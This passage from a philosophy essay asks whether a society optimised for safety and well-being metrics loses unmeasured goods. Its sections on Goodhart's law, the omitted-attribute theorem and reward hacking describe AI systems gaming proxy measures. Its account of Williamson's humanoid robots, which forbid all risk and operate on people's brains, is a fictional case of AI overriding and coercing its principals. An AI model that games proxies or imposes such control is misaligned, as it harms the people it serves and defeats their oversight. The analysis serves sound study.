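Iris could make every choice for herself and still find that little depends on what she does. Susan Wolf, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), argues that a life has meaning when a person loves things that are worthy of love and engages with them positively. She discusses a version of the Sisyphus myth in which the gods make him enjoy rolling his stone uphill forever. He is satisfied, but on her account his life still isn't meaningful, because the activity has no value beyond his enjoyment.

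Thaddeus Metz puts less weight on enjoyment. He requires a person to orient herself to the good in a way that produces value. A nurse who finds her work dull can meet this condition, but someone who only admires good causes cannot. This is harder in Alderby. If Iris notices that two neighbours have fallen out and goes round to help, a trained mediator may already be there. Even if she gets there first, she only saves the mediator a trip, because the neighbours would have made up either way. Nick Bostrom has tried to answer Metz for an imagined society that has solved all its practical problems.

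A serious objection is that much of this value comes from putting things right. A doctor may do the most meaningful work of her life during an epidemic, but nobody thinks that makes an epidemic worth having. If rescue is valuable because danger is bad, a town with fewer people to rescue has lost only some of its need for rescue. The objection doesn't apply to work that creates something good, such as bringing up children, composing music or building boats. People in Alderby still raise children and compose, but boatbuilding ended there because no young person wanted to do it.

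Wolf's account also depends on some things being worthy of love whatever people think of them, and she does not offer a theory of which things those are. It is also not settled whether meaning is separate from well-being. If meaning is part of what makes a life go well for the person living it, we can already use Q to compare Iris's life with the lives other people would have had. A loss of meaning is a loss beyond well-being only if two people can be equally well off while one has a more meaningful life.

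### Human excellence and bad lives

Perfectionism is the view that what matters is how good human lives are by some objective standard, not mainly how they feel. Its usual examples of excellence include great art, knowledge, deep relationships and moral virtue. Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, considers a version on which a change is for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even when it brings a large net benefit to the people it affects. He imagines a series of changes in which the world loses Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, then Verona.

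A hand-built boat is valuable, but probably not comparable to Venice. G. A. Cohen's conservatism fits the boatyard more closely. He argues that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist instead of replacing them with something slightly better.

Perfectionists have to decide which lives are good, and von Platz thinks the attempts have failed. Some rely on a dubious theory of human nature, nobody has shown that particular ways of life are best, and a state that promotes a few favoured ones gives its citizens good reason to object. He therefore proposes negative perfectionism, which requires only a judgement that some kinds of life are objectively bad. His argument is short:

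1. Some human lives are objectively bad.
2. We should avoid promoting what is objectively bad.
3. Some basic political, legal and economic institutions promote such lives.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore avoid those institutions.

He illustrates the difference in freedom with the choice of a number. Someone who must pick either 2 or 3 has little freedom, but someone who may pick any number except 2 and 3 has infinitely many options. A critic could therefore object to one feature of Alderby without knowing what the ideal town would look like.

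Von Platz takes his example of a bad life from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that the desire for other people's esteem can be healthy or inflamed. Émile, the boy in Rousseau's book on education, has the healthy kind and wants approval for what he has done well. A person with the inflamed kind wants respect whether or not she has earned it, and becomes envious, deceitful and anxious. Alderby's hired audiences might encourage something similar. Performers who always have a full room get used to applause that doesn't depend on how they played, and might eventually stop caring whether they have earned it.

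But Rousseau's people are also unhappy, immoral and unfree, so a welfarist can deplore their lives without becoming a perfectionist. Iris and her friends are content, so to criticise their lives von Platz needs what he calls the strong version of his view, on which a life can be bad in itself, even if it leads to no unhappiness or wrongdoing. He defends that version too, but admits his argument for it is less conclusive. He also concedes that fully describing what has gone wrong in such a life requires some account of a good one.

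In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger imagine people whose surroundings make them fully predictable and programmable. These people would still be human and need not be unhappy, but they would have lost much of what matters about being human. Frischmann and Selinger think that several ideas of a good life are reasonable and that societies should leave room for people to pursue them. Alderby's council influences where residents swim, how they argue and who comes to their birthdays, but that is far from programming them.

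### What a welfarist can say in reply

A welfarist can accept Q and still reject any value that benefits nobody. Suppose a future council reopens the quarry pool to produce a more courageous generation, expecting nobody's life to go better as a result, and a boy drowns there. The council cannot tell his parents who was supposed to benefit, as it could if it had wanted other teenagers to have happier summers. It can say only that Alderby now contains more excellence. His parents might reasonably reply that excellence which did nobody any good was not worth their son's life. Von Platz describes the liberal principle behind their complaint, which is that political authority must rest on principles its subjects could reasonably accept.

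She can also explain why self-direction, meaning and excellence seem valuable apart from their benefits. People who choose their own work tend to care about it, useful work brings gratitude, and good music gives pleasure. Someone asked to imagine excellence that benefits nobody may still imagine the usual benefits without realising it. If this explanation is right, people should be less convinced that these things have value apart from their benefits when an example clearly removes the benefits, as with a great symphony that nobody ever plays, hears or reads.

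She does not have to be a hedonist either. If she holds an objective-list theory, she can count self-direction, meaning and excellence as parts of well-being. The third generation may then be worse off than the people who would have lived in its place, and Q accounts for the loss. She only has to deny that such a loss could exist apart from anyone's life, as people suppose when they mourn a craft that did not benefit anyone or matter to anyone's life.

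The boy's drowning is a very good reason for the council not to reopen the pool, but it doesn't show that nothing was lost when it closed. A value can be real and still be too weak to justify a death. Most people would let Venice sink to save a child, and would still think the world had lost something besides the enjoyment of future tourists.

The objection also has less force when nobody has to give anything up. Von Platz's principle applies when other things are equal, and it concerns the design of institutions, so it doesn't by itself forbid anyone to live badly. If Alderby could be just as safe and friendly without hired audiences, it could justify dropping them without showing that they harm anyone. A welfarist who thinks the two arrangements are equally good has to say that the choice between them doesn't matter.

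### Muzak and potatoes

Q applies only when the populations being compared are the same size, and a safe town will usually have more people because fewer of them die young. A welfarist therefore needs a way to compare populations of different sizes. The simplest is to add up everyone's well-being, but Parfit's best-known objection to this gives some reason to think that something besides well-being matters.

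Suppose, with invented units, that world A has ten billion people, each with a well-being of 100, and world Z has 2,000 billion people, each with a well-being of 1. Nobody in Z suffers, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". On the total view, Z is better because its well-being adds up to 2,000 billion, compared with 1,000 billion in A. Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion, and most philosophers have agreed with him that it is hard to accept.

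He thinks that people recoil from Z both because the lives there are barely worth living and because most of the best things in life are gone. To separate these reasons, he changes the story so that everyone in Z has one of the best experiences or activities once in their life, and muzak and potatoes for the rest. Z still seems worse than A to him, but less repugnant than before. He concludes that we are concerned partly about the best things disappearing from the world, and not only about how much each life is worth to the person living it.

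Still, Z is a poor test. Venkatesh (2020) points out in *Repugnance and Perfection* that people with ordinary human minds would find such a life extremely boring, and that boredom lowers well-being, so Parfit has to stipulate that the inhabitants have a different psychology. A reader who forgets this may be objecting to something like Marta's flat evenings, which a welfarist already counts as bad.

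Venkatesh also shows that a barely positive life needn't be drab. He imagines people who have the art, friendships and achievements of world A, but whose chronic pain makes their lives only just worth living. This suggests a better test than Parfit's. The test compares two populations of the same size, one with drab lives and one with art, friendship and chronic pain, where everyone in both has a well-being of 1. If well-being is all that matters, neither population is better. Anyone who thinks the one with art and friendship is better has a reason to reject welfarism, unless she is tacitly assuming that its people are better off.

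On this test the perfectionist prefers the population in pain, whereas a council like Alderby's would presumably choose the other. Readers may be less sure which population is better than they were when comparing A and Z. Venkatesh concludes that perfectionism is a reason to think that some kinds of barely positive lives could not be better than world A, however many there were, but not a reason to think this of every such kind.

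In a late paper that Venkatesh quotes, Parfit argues that a world without art, science, deep love or morally good people would be worse than one that had them, even if it had more well-being and shared it more equally. This contradicts welfarism. But he had already seen a difficulty with such claims, because good things shade into one another. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other music is nearly as good as Haydn, and small steps lead down to muzak. It is hard to say at which step a loss becomes so serious that no amount of lesser goods can make up for it, and Parfit admitted that perfectionism seemed to him "at times, crazy".

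Alderby also changed in small steps, but losing a pool, a boatyard and a few unsupervised quarrels did not end art or love there. The town still has concerts, friends and, presumably, good people. Parfit's case gives reason to think that a society could lose something of value while its total well-being rose, but that society would have to lose far more than Alderby did.

### A loss that nobody would ever recognise

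Suppose no resident or visitor ever believes that anything is missing from Alderby. Whether something could still be missing depends partly on what makes things valuable. Realists hold that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, so a whole town could lose one and never find out. On a rival view, a thing's value depends on the attitudes people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Residents could still overlook a loss all their lives on this view, but it would count as a loss only if they would regret it under those conditions.

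In *Does Victimless Damage Exist?*, Cabezas (2020) applies this contrast to damage without an aware victim. For a realist, whether anyone knows of any damage makes no difference to whether something is wrong, whereas subjectivists usually tie damage to someone who can suffer it. She remarks that in non-identity cases the one who loses something is an ideal version of the person that exists only in a spectator's mind. An outsider who pities Iris may be pitying an ideal version of her. Cabezas would still take such cases seriously without accepting realism, by treating moral damage as a matter of degree and giving weight to a second-person perspective.

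Regret is a confusing test for the third generation. If the council had acted differently, neither Iris nor her friends would exist, so she has an excellent reason to be glad that it didn't. Parfit discusses the same problem for the fourteen-year-old's child, who can accept that it would have been better if his mother had waited, without regretting that he was born. It would be more useful to ask Iris which kind of town she would want for strangers whose existence didn't depend on her answer.

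Her answer would also reflect her upbringing. To be fully informed, she would need some sense of what it is like to rely on her own judgement in a dangerous place, which she won't get from a leaflet about the quarry. Older people's answers would be subject to the same bias towards the familiar as Mill's test for higher pleasures. Idealised residents might also disagree, and the theory would then have to specify whose attitudes count, or allow that the town has lost something by some people's values but not by others'.

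Neither view of value settles whether welfarism is true. A realist can be a hedonist and think that Iris's generation has lost nothing. Someone who ties value to attitudes can think that the generation has lost something other than well-being, if informed people would care about boatbuilding for its own sake.

The two views differ about what evidence could show. If value depends on informed attitudes, people who understood enough would report any loss, although no council could fully arrange for them to reach that understanding. Only a view close to realism therefore allows for a loss that no one could ever report. Realists still need a reason to believe that Alderby has suffered such a loss. They usually appeal to considered judgements about cases like the two populations, but on their own view everyone who makes those judgements could be wrong.

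## What optimising a measure does to goods it leaves out

If Alderby has lost any of its boatbuilding, courage or lively evenings, the loss was an unintended side effect of the council improving six numbers that don't measure them. Economists and computer scientists have modelled how this can happen. They assume that the measure leaves out some good, then work out what happens to that good as people or machines push the measure up.

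### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Campbell's law similarly holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor.

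Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people tend to run together under this name.

Regressional Goodhart happens when a proxy measure equals the goal plus random error, so the highest-scoring cases are usually both good and lucky. Suppose Alderby's council surveys residents to find the happiest street and copy it. If real well-being and survey error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, then when a street scores 2 points above average, its real well-being is only about 1 point above average. The council will be disappointed, though it has still picked a better street than most. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

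Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. When Alderby's programme began, most injuries may have come from bad roads and unguarded machines, which the council could fix without taking away anything residents valued. Thirty years later, the remaining injuries may come mostly from football, tree climbing and cooking. Cutting the rate further could then mean restricting activities that residents value.

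In causal Goodhart, the intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. A teacher who alters her pupils' grades raises the grades without teaching anyone anything. Alderby's hired audiences are similar, since a full room was good evidence that people liked the band until people were paid to attend.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the measure for their own purposes. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. An Alderby clinic that lost money whenever depression rose might coach its patients through the screening.

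In most of these examples, a measure stops tracking what it was meant to track. Alderby is a harder case, because far fewer of its people really are dying of injuries. Its dashboard could be accurate about everything it covers and still omit what the town has lost.

### The omitted-attribute theorem

Economists studied this problem before AI researchers did. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits the basic result to Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people shift their effort towards measured tasks.

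Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about a person who gives a robot an incomplete goal. The mathematics doesn't depend on the robot being a machine, so it can equally describe a council with a dashboard. Their model makes five assumptions:

1. The person values several attributes of the world, and more of any one is better if the others stay the same.
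2. The attributes compete. Only some combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of the available room.
3. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
4. The measure rewards increases in some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
5. The robot keeps improving the measure for as long as it can.

If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Suppose the robot had stopped with one of them still above its floor. It could have lowered that attribute a little, used the freed room to raise a measured one, and scored higher, so it wouldn't have stopped there. This happens even though lowering an omitted attribute doesn't itself raise the score.

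Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, because the floor might be comfortable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation eventually drives the person's total below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor, and moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the second condition holds, since each further gain in a measured good is worth less while the good it displaces becomes scarcer.

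The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they measure only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises those two, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same thing happens whichever pair of attributes the designers measure, so choosing a different pair would not prevent the decline.

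### Ten units of effort

Suppose Alderby has ten units of effort to divide between safety, *s*, and some good that nobody measures, *u*. The true value is √s + √u, so each good has diminishing returns, but the dashboard shows only √s.

| Safety (s) | Unmeasured good (u) | Dashboard | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
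| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

True value is highest when the ten units are split evenly. A council that maximises the dashboard reading will instead put all ten into safety, which raises the reading from 2.24 to 3.16 and lowers true value from 4.47 to 3.16.

Most of that loss comes at the end. A town loses only 0.09 by moving from 5 units of safety to 7, but it loses 0.84 by adding the tenth unit. A town that starts with 1 unit also gains a good deal before it loses anything, and Alderby, with its high original rate of fatal injury, may well have started there. The dashboard reading rises at every step, so a council that watches only the dashboard cannot tell when it has gone too far.

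How bad the outcome can get depends on whether people can do without *u* altogether. With square roots, true value never falls below 3.16. If true value were instead ln s + ln u, it would be 3.22 at the even split and about −2.3 when *u* was 0.01, and it would fall without limit as *u* approached zero. The logarithmic version is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, and it might suit a good such as friendship better than it suits wooden boats.

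The example contains a loss only because its definition of true value includes √u. If true value were √s alone, ten units of safety would be the best division, and the dashboard would still read 3.16. Neither the reading nor the theorem shows whether a town has lost something or never had anything else worth keeping. A sceptic about unfelt losses can therefore accept the mathematics but deny that Tom's genuine audience belongs in the formula, which returns the dispute to arguments about value.

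### When the omitted good survives

A real good may be in no danger if it needs none of the ten units. If *u* stays at 5 whatever the council does, putting all ten units into safety raises true value from 4.47 to 5.40. The view across the harbour is probably like this, and so are most of the jokes people tell each other. But a good can conflict with safety even when it needs almost no money. Leaving the quarry pool open cost the council next to nothing, but jumping off a ledge into cold water always carries some risk of drowning.

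Safety can also produce the omitted good, since people who would have drowned live to make friends and music. Suppose each unit of safety also yields half a unit of *u*. Full safety then gives a true value of 5.40, against 4.97 for an even split of effort, so the council does best by following its dashboard and putting all its effort into safety. If each unit of safety yields only a fifth of a unit of *u*, full safety gives 4.58, while the best division, with about seven units for safety, gives 4.74. The fact that safety can produce other goods is probably the best answer a defender of Alderby can make to the theorem, but it depends on facts about particular goods that the theorem does not supply.

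Stopping early would also prevent the loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this for AI systems. A capable enough system that maximises a proxy does worse than the status quo, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true goal. But even when proxies can contain only a little of that information, some proxy improves on the status quo if the system's capabilities are limited enough. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a safe amount of optimisation exists, but it gives little help to a council that has to decide when to stop and can't see *u*.

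The effect of optimising a measure also depends on how the measure goes wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the result depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. A measure that is always slightly wrong is therefore less dangerous than one that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some errors even help in one common method of training AI systems.

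Finally, the council may have few options. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022 about "unhackable" measures. Roughly, a measure is unhackable if nobody can improve it at the expense of the true goal. When the range of possible policies is rich enough, a measure that can distinguish between them is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true goal does. When the list of policies is finite, a simpler unhackable measure exists, apart from some technical exceptions. If Alderby could choose only between 1 and 5 units of safety, the option that scored higher on its present dashboard would be the better one. If it could also choose 10, the highest-scoring option would be the worst of the three.

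Adding *u* to the dashboard isn't always enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that a measure can include everything people care about and still lead to catastrophe if it gives those things the wrong relative weights. Suppose Alderby's new dashboard shows 3√s + √u, which counts safety three times as heavily as it should. The council will then choose 9 units of safety and 1 of *u*, for a true value of 4.00. This is still worse than an even split, but it recovers about two thirds of the value lost under the old dashboard. The theorem proves only that some badly weighted measure would be catastrophic, so it isn't a reason to stop trying to include more of what people care about.

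### An index made of hours

*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes an index that governments could use to regulate automation. The index multiplies three components: agency, economic stability and wellbeing. Agency depends on employment, on whether wages are high enough to live on, and on how much of the time that automation frees goes to family and rest. Economic stability depends on employment and on national income adjusted for inequality. The formula for wellbeing uses only family time and rest time.

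The baseline is an American adult who works full time. Excluding weekends, sleep, travel and personal care, she has 55 hours a week and spends 40 working, 7 with her family and 8 resting. With the weights Kandasamy uses, wellbeing is the square root of (family hours ÷ 7) × (rest hours ÷ 8), so her starting score is 1. If automation does ten hours of her work, and she gives five of those hours to her family and five to rest, her score rises to √(12/7 × 13/8), or about 1.67.

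Many changes to her life would not affect that score. She and her husband could spend their twelve hours talking, or watching separate screens in the same room. She could use her rest to learn the cello or just to pass the time. Her closest friend could move away. She could be in pain, grieving or frightened, and the formula would still give 1.67 if her hours stayed the same. If she left boatbuilding for an office job with the same pay and hours, no part of the index would change. Even Alderby's dashboard would register some of these changes, because it counts illness and depression.

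Kandasamy says the component measures the quality of what free time produces, including connection with family and the capacity to develop skills, but the formula measures only the quantity of time. He designed the index to warn governments when automation threatens economic stability, though, and hours are easy to count. The gap does damage only when someone treats the score as an account of how people are doing, but calling it a welfare metric encourages people to do so.

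Kandasamy also trained three learning agents to maximise the index in a simulated economy resembling the United States. The agents represented government, industry and the population, and the index was their only reward. They automated 30 to 40 hours of work a week. Wellbeing rose to between 2.0 and 2.4, while agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75 because wages had dropped below the living-wage floor. The overall score reached 1.4 to 1.7, although Kandasamy's equations had predicted a peak of 0.895 for that economy. The comparison isn't exact, since the equations hold fixed some quantities that the agents could change, and the simulation is not evidence about real economies. But it clearly illustrates the weighting problem, because wages were already in the index and the agents let them fall because extra free time raised the score more. Kandasamy concludes that governments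 should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately and not rely on the total.

### When people adopt the measure as their own

Someone who notices that a measure is doing damage can change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model, where a person reviews the situation at regular intervals and directs the robot to improve whatever matters most at that moment. For example, at 9 units of safety and 1 of *u*, a little more *u* is worth three times as much as a little more safety, so a sensible reviewer would switch the measure to *u*. The guarantee requires that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Another remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the measure is a real gain, but this is hard to do when nobody has a list of those attributes.

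Regular review also assumes a reviewer who still wants *u*. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described a process, which he calls value capture, that could leave a town without one. A person begins with rich and subtle values. She enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the number takes over her reasoning. Someone buys a step counter for the sake of her health and ends up caring about steps. A scholar who wanted to understand something ends up wanting citations. (Economists use the same phrase for the unrelated question of who ends up with the profits.)

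Suppose Alderby's newspaper prints every street's satisfaction score each spring. After ten years, Marta judges her year by whether her street's score rose. Her evenings are as dull as ever, but when the council adds a question about boredom to the survey, she writes that it isn't important. In the terms of the example, she used to value √s + √u and now values √s. By her present standards, ten units of safety and none of *u* is the best Alderby could do, so a reviewer who consults her will find nothing to correct. Her case resembles an adaptive preference, except that her values have narrowed to match what the council measures rather than what is available.

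Whether Marta has still lost something depends on the theory of well-being. On a simple desire theory, it is hard to identify a loss, because she now gets what she wants. An objective-list theorist can say that she is still missing a good, and so can a hedonist, if livelier evenings would have given her more pleasure. On the objective-list and hedonist views, value capture hides the loss from the reviewer but doesn't reduce it.

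Value capture can be hard to tell apart from learning. Residents who have seen many accidents prevented may care more about safety than their grandparents did because they understand it better. It would be a bad sign if Marta could give no reason for wanting a higher score except that it was higher, but many people can't explain why they value things they are right to value. Simplified goals can also be useful. People playing a game care intensely about points for an evening and then stop, and a step counter gets some people out of the house who would otherwise have stayed in. Nguyen's examples make it plausible that individuals are captured in this way. It would be much more unusual for a whole town to be captured so completely that no resident or visitor objected, and the examples don't establish that this happens.

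### Aiming at flourishing instead

Some AI researchers have made a complaint about their own field that could also apply to Alderby. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm. They write that a system can meet a growing list of constraints and still be "subtly miscalibrated", and that a system that only avoids harm ends up somewhere in a large region of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". They compare the field to psychology in the twentieth century, when psychologists became good at diagnosing illness but found that their measures could not by themselves determine what a good life is.

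The paper's examples, systems that flatter users, distract them or state falsehoods with confidence, don't quite fit the question about safe societies. The paper acknowledges that these faults can do significant harm, and researchers already study them. A checklist that omits flattery therefore misses a harm, whereas the question here is whether a good can disappear when nobody is harmed. The general point doesn't depend on these examples because it is about what safety means, and preventing every injury in Alderby would not by itself give anyone there a purpose.

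In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose measuring the good life directly, using indicators for six dimensions of flourishing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They define the "return on flourishing" of a policy or AI system as the change in flourishing divided by the cost of producing it.

Their discussion of loneliness is the most relevant to Alderby, whose dashboard shows loneliness falling. They point out that a person's loneliness score can stay the same while she spends fewer hours with people she loves, has fewer people to call when she is ill, and is less close to the friends she still has. The community around her can also weaken in ways that don't show up in any one person's answers. Paid guests at birthday parties might have these effects. But most of these losses could be measured and simply aren't, so they are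 a reason to add measures to the dashboard.

A longer dashboard still needs sensible weights, and Ruan and colleagues do not trust the total on its own. An AI system should ordinarily go ahead only if it meets five conditions:

- Overall flourishing is higher than it would otherwise have been.
- No dimension falls below a threshold set in advance.
- No group suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other reasonable weights and measures.
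- No feasible alternative does better.

They imagine a company whose new AI tools raise output by 15% and cut errors by 12%, while its workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning. The project succeeds on a conventional appraisal, but on theirs it has to be redesigned.

Thresholds handle the weighting problem well. In the ten-unit example, a rule that *u* may not fall below 3 would limit the council to 7 units of safety, giving a true value of 4.38, which is almost the best possible. But such a rule protects only goods within the six dimensions. A council that pursued flourishing scores hard enough could deplete any good outside them, as it could deplete *u* when the old dashboard left it out.

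Ruan and colleagues are cautious about optimising their measure, though not entirely consistent. They give a formula for building flourishing into the objectives of AI systems, and expect flourishing to become the dominant goal in an economy of abundance. But they also state that nobody has calibrated the weights or run a field trial, and that the measure is not ready to serve as a reward for an AI system acting on its own. In a companion paper, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) denies that a single index could be the complete moral truth, and warns that AI systems may become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create or narrow.

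Both teams try to keep experts from imposing their idea of the good life on everyone else. Laukkonen and colleagues would let users and communities decide what a system should aim at, and they could choose one that simply follows instructions. Ruan and colleagues would have the people affected help set the thresholds. These proposals offer reasonable protection against an overbearing council, but they rely on residents still caring about what the old dashboard left out. If the whole town had come to think as Marta does, residents would answer the consultation sincerely and set the threshold for *u* at zero.

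## Imagined societies without danger or distress

Writers have often imagined whole populations that think as Marta now does. Few of their stories remove a single good and change nothing else. Most remove danger and distress but also add lies, force or brain damage, so a reader who feels that the inhabitants have lost something may be reacting to any of these.

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville feared that democratic citizens might come under an immense but mild "tutelary" power that would look after them and spare them the trouble of thinking. The narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) rejects the crystal palace, a future society that has calculated everyone's best interests, because nobody there could act on a foolish wish of his own. The astronaut in Stanisław Lem's *Return from the Stars* (1961) comes home after more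 than a century to find that every child now receives a treatment that removes the capacity for violence, and that people have lost their taste for risk along with it.

Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a World State that grows people in bottles, trains them to like their station and keeps them content with a drug. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", first printed in *Astounding* (1947), robots protect people. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

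| Society | Deception | Coercion | Stunted abilities | Absence of risk | Human effort made pointless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tocqueville's tutelary power | Slight: citizens feel free because they elect their guardians | Mild: many small rules | Yes: they stop judging for themselves | Mostly | No: they stay industrious |
| Dostoevsky's crystal palace | No | Unclear: calculation replaces choice | Yes: the will withers | Yes | Partly: nothing is left to decide |
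| Huxley's World State | Yes: banned books, slogans taught during sleep | Yes: exile for misfits | Yes: the state makes lower castes dim | Mostly | Partly: officials preserve unneeded jobs |
| Williamson's humanoids | Yes: operations erase memories | Yes: they forbid whatever is dangerous | Yes: through brain surgery | Yes | Yes |
| Lem's future Earth | Little | Yes: children can't refuse the treatment | Yes: aggression and daring | Yes | Partly: robots do much of the work |
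| Bostrom's solved world | No | No | No: abilities grow | Mostly | Yes |

All six societies are nearly free of danger, but they don't seem equally bad. If the World State strikes a reader as horrible and the solved world as merely puzzling, the absence of risk can't explain the difference. Deception, coercion or stunted abilities probably explain it, but it is hard to tell which, because five of the six societies stunt people's abilities and most of those also use force.

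### The order to guard people from harm

Williamson's hero, Underhill, sells simple robots that do chores in the small town of Two Rivers. On his way home he passes a new shop whose sign, as *Astounding* printed it, advertises machines built "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The machines are small black robots called humanoids, and they take over the town in stages:

1. They offer to work for nothing. The encyclopedia article *With Folded Hands* mentions police officers and bank tellers among the people they replace, and they soon drive Underhill out of business.
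2. They forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, as Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* puts it in a notice of Williamson's later novel and the original story.
3. When people find this protection frustrating, the humanoids operate on their brains. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, the surgery removes the impulse to rebel and even the memory of having rebelled.

At the end of the story, Underhill insists that he is happy so that the humanoids won't operate on him. He sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

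The humanoids can do all this without malice. Almost everything people do carries some risk, and their order sets no acceptable level, so they keep intervening long after a sensible council would have stopped. If misery counts as harm, the order also leads to the surgery. A man who is miserable because the robots won't let him drive must be protected from his misery, and operating on him is safer than letting him drive again.

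The order also requires the humanoids to obey, except when obeying would put someone at risk. Troynovant notes that Isaac Asimov's better-known laws of robotics set the same basic rules. An Asimov robot may not let a human being come to harm through inaction, and it obeys people only when doing so would not break that rule.

Before the surgery, Two Rivers isn't a safe society in the relevant sense, because its people are visibly distressed and a survey would show it. After the surgery, every indicator might look excellent. Someone who accepts the experience requirement can still object, because the operation narrows what people can think and feel.

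Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* is an appreciation of the story written for an award that honours pro-freedom fiction, and most of the story's horror does seem to come from coercion. If the humanoids stepped aside whenever anyone told them to, Underhill could drive, climb ladders and keep his memories. He would still have no customers, because nobody pays for a clumsy robot when a better one is free, and he might still wonder what to do with himself. His situation would then be close to the one Bostrom describes.

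### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom assumes that people have developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom distinguishes two ways human effort could become redundant.

Shallow redundancy means machines do all the paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope by developing a leisure culture, in which schools and customs prepare them for hobbies, art, sport, games and conversation instead of jobs. He gives historical examples of people who lived somewhat like this.

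Deep redundancy also removes the practical reasons for what people do in their free time. Suppose Iris runs to keep fit and studies Italian so that she can read Dante. Losing her job wouldn't affect either reason. But in the solved world, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she woke up fluent. If she kept running, it would have to be because she liked it or cared about getting fit by her own effort.

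Bostrom is mostly optimistic about such a life. He thinks it could contain intense pleasure and beauty, and that people with enhanced minds could appreciate far more than anyone can now. It needn't be passive, because an AI could design tasks that stretch people's new abilities. He calls this artificial purpose. People already give themselves such purposes when they climb a mountain that has a cable car. Computers have been better than people at chess for decades, and people still play it with passion. But a chess player usually has other things that need doing, and nobody knows how she would feel about the game if nothing else did.

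Some people would still ask what the point of living in a solved world would be. On Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires producing value, which someone whose efforts are wholly redundant can't do. Bostrom replies that such a person can still orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it. They would have more to love and more time to love it, and he asks why that shouldn't be enough for a meaningful life. He also offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", on which a meaningful life needn't produce anything good.

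His reply has some force, since a bedridden woman who adores her grandchildren and listens to Bach all day may have a meaningful life even though she no longer accomplishes much. But her love probably benefits her grandchildren. People also tend to want to help those they love when they are in trouble, and in the solved world a machine has always helped first.

People may never become completely redundant, though. If Marta has hurt a friend, a machine can write a better apology than she can, but it can't apologise for her. The same is true of forgiving someone, keeping a promise, or choosing to spend an evening with one person over another. These acts are valuable partly because of who performs them. A solved world that kept them would still give people things to do that matter to someone else, which artificial purpose doesn't offer.

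Hammerton's main criticism is that Bostrom suggests rich experience might make up for a shortage of meaning without saying how to weigh one against the other. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose an ordinary good life scores 50 for experience and 40 for meaning, while a life in the solved world scores 100 and 10. If the two goods count equally, life in the solved world scores higher, by 110 to 90. If meaning counts three times as much as experience, the ordinary life scores higher, by 170 to 130. Until someone defends a set of weights, nobody can say whether Bostrom's utopia is an improvement. Hammerton adds that Bostrom presents one plausible theory on which utopian lives are meaningful but doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals.

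Bostrom compares his method to a particle accelerator because extreme conditions may reveal what our values are made of. Hammerton complains that the book never returns to this idea, but the idea is a good reason to prefer Bostrom's example to the others. Nobody in his imagined world is lied to, bullied or brain-damaged, so if something still seems to be missing, the most likely explanation is that nothing depends on what people do.

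### Mond and the Savage

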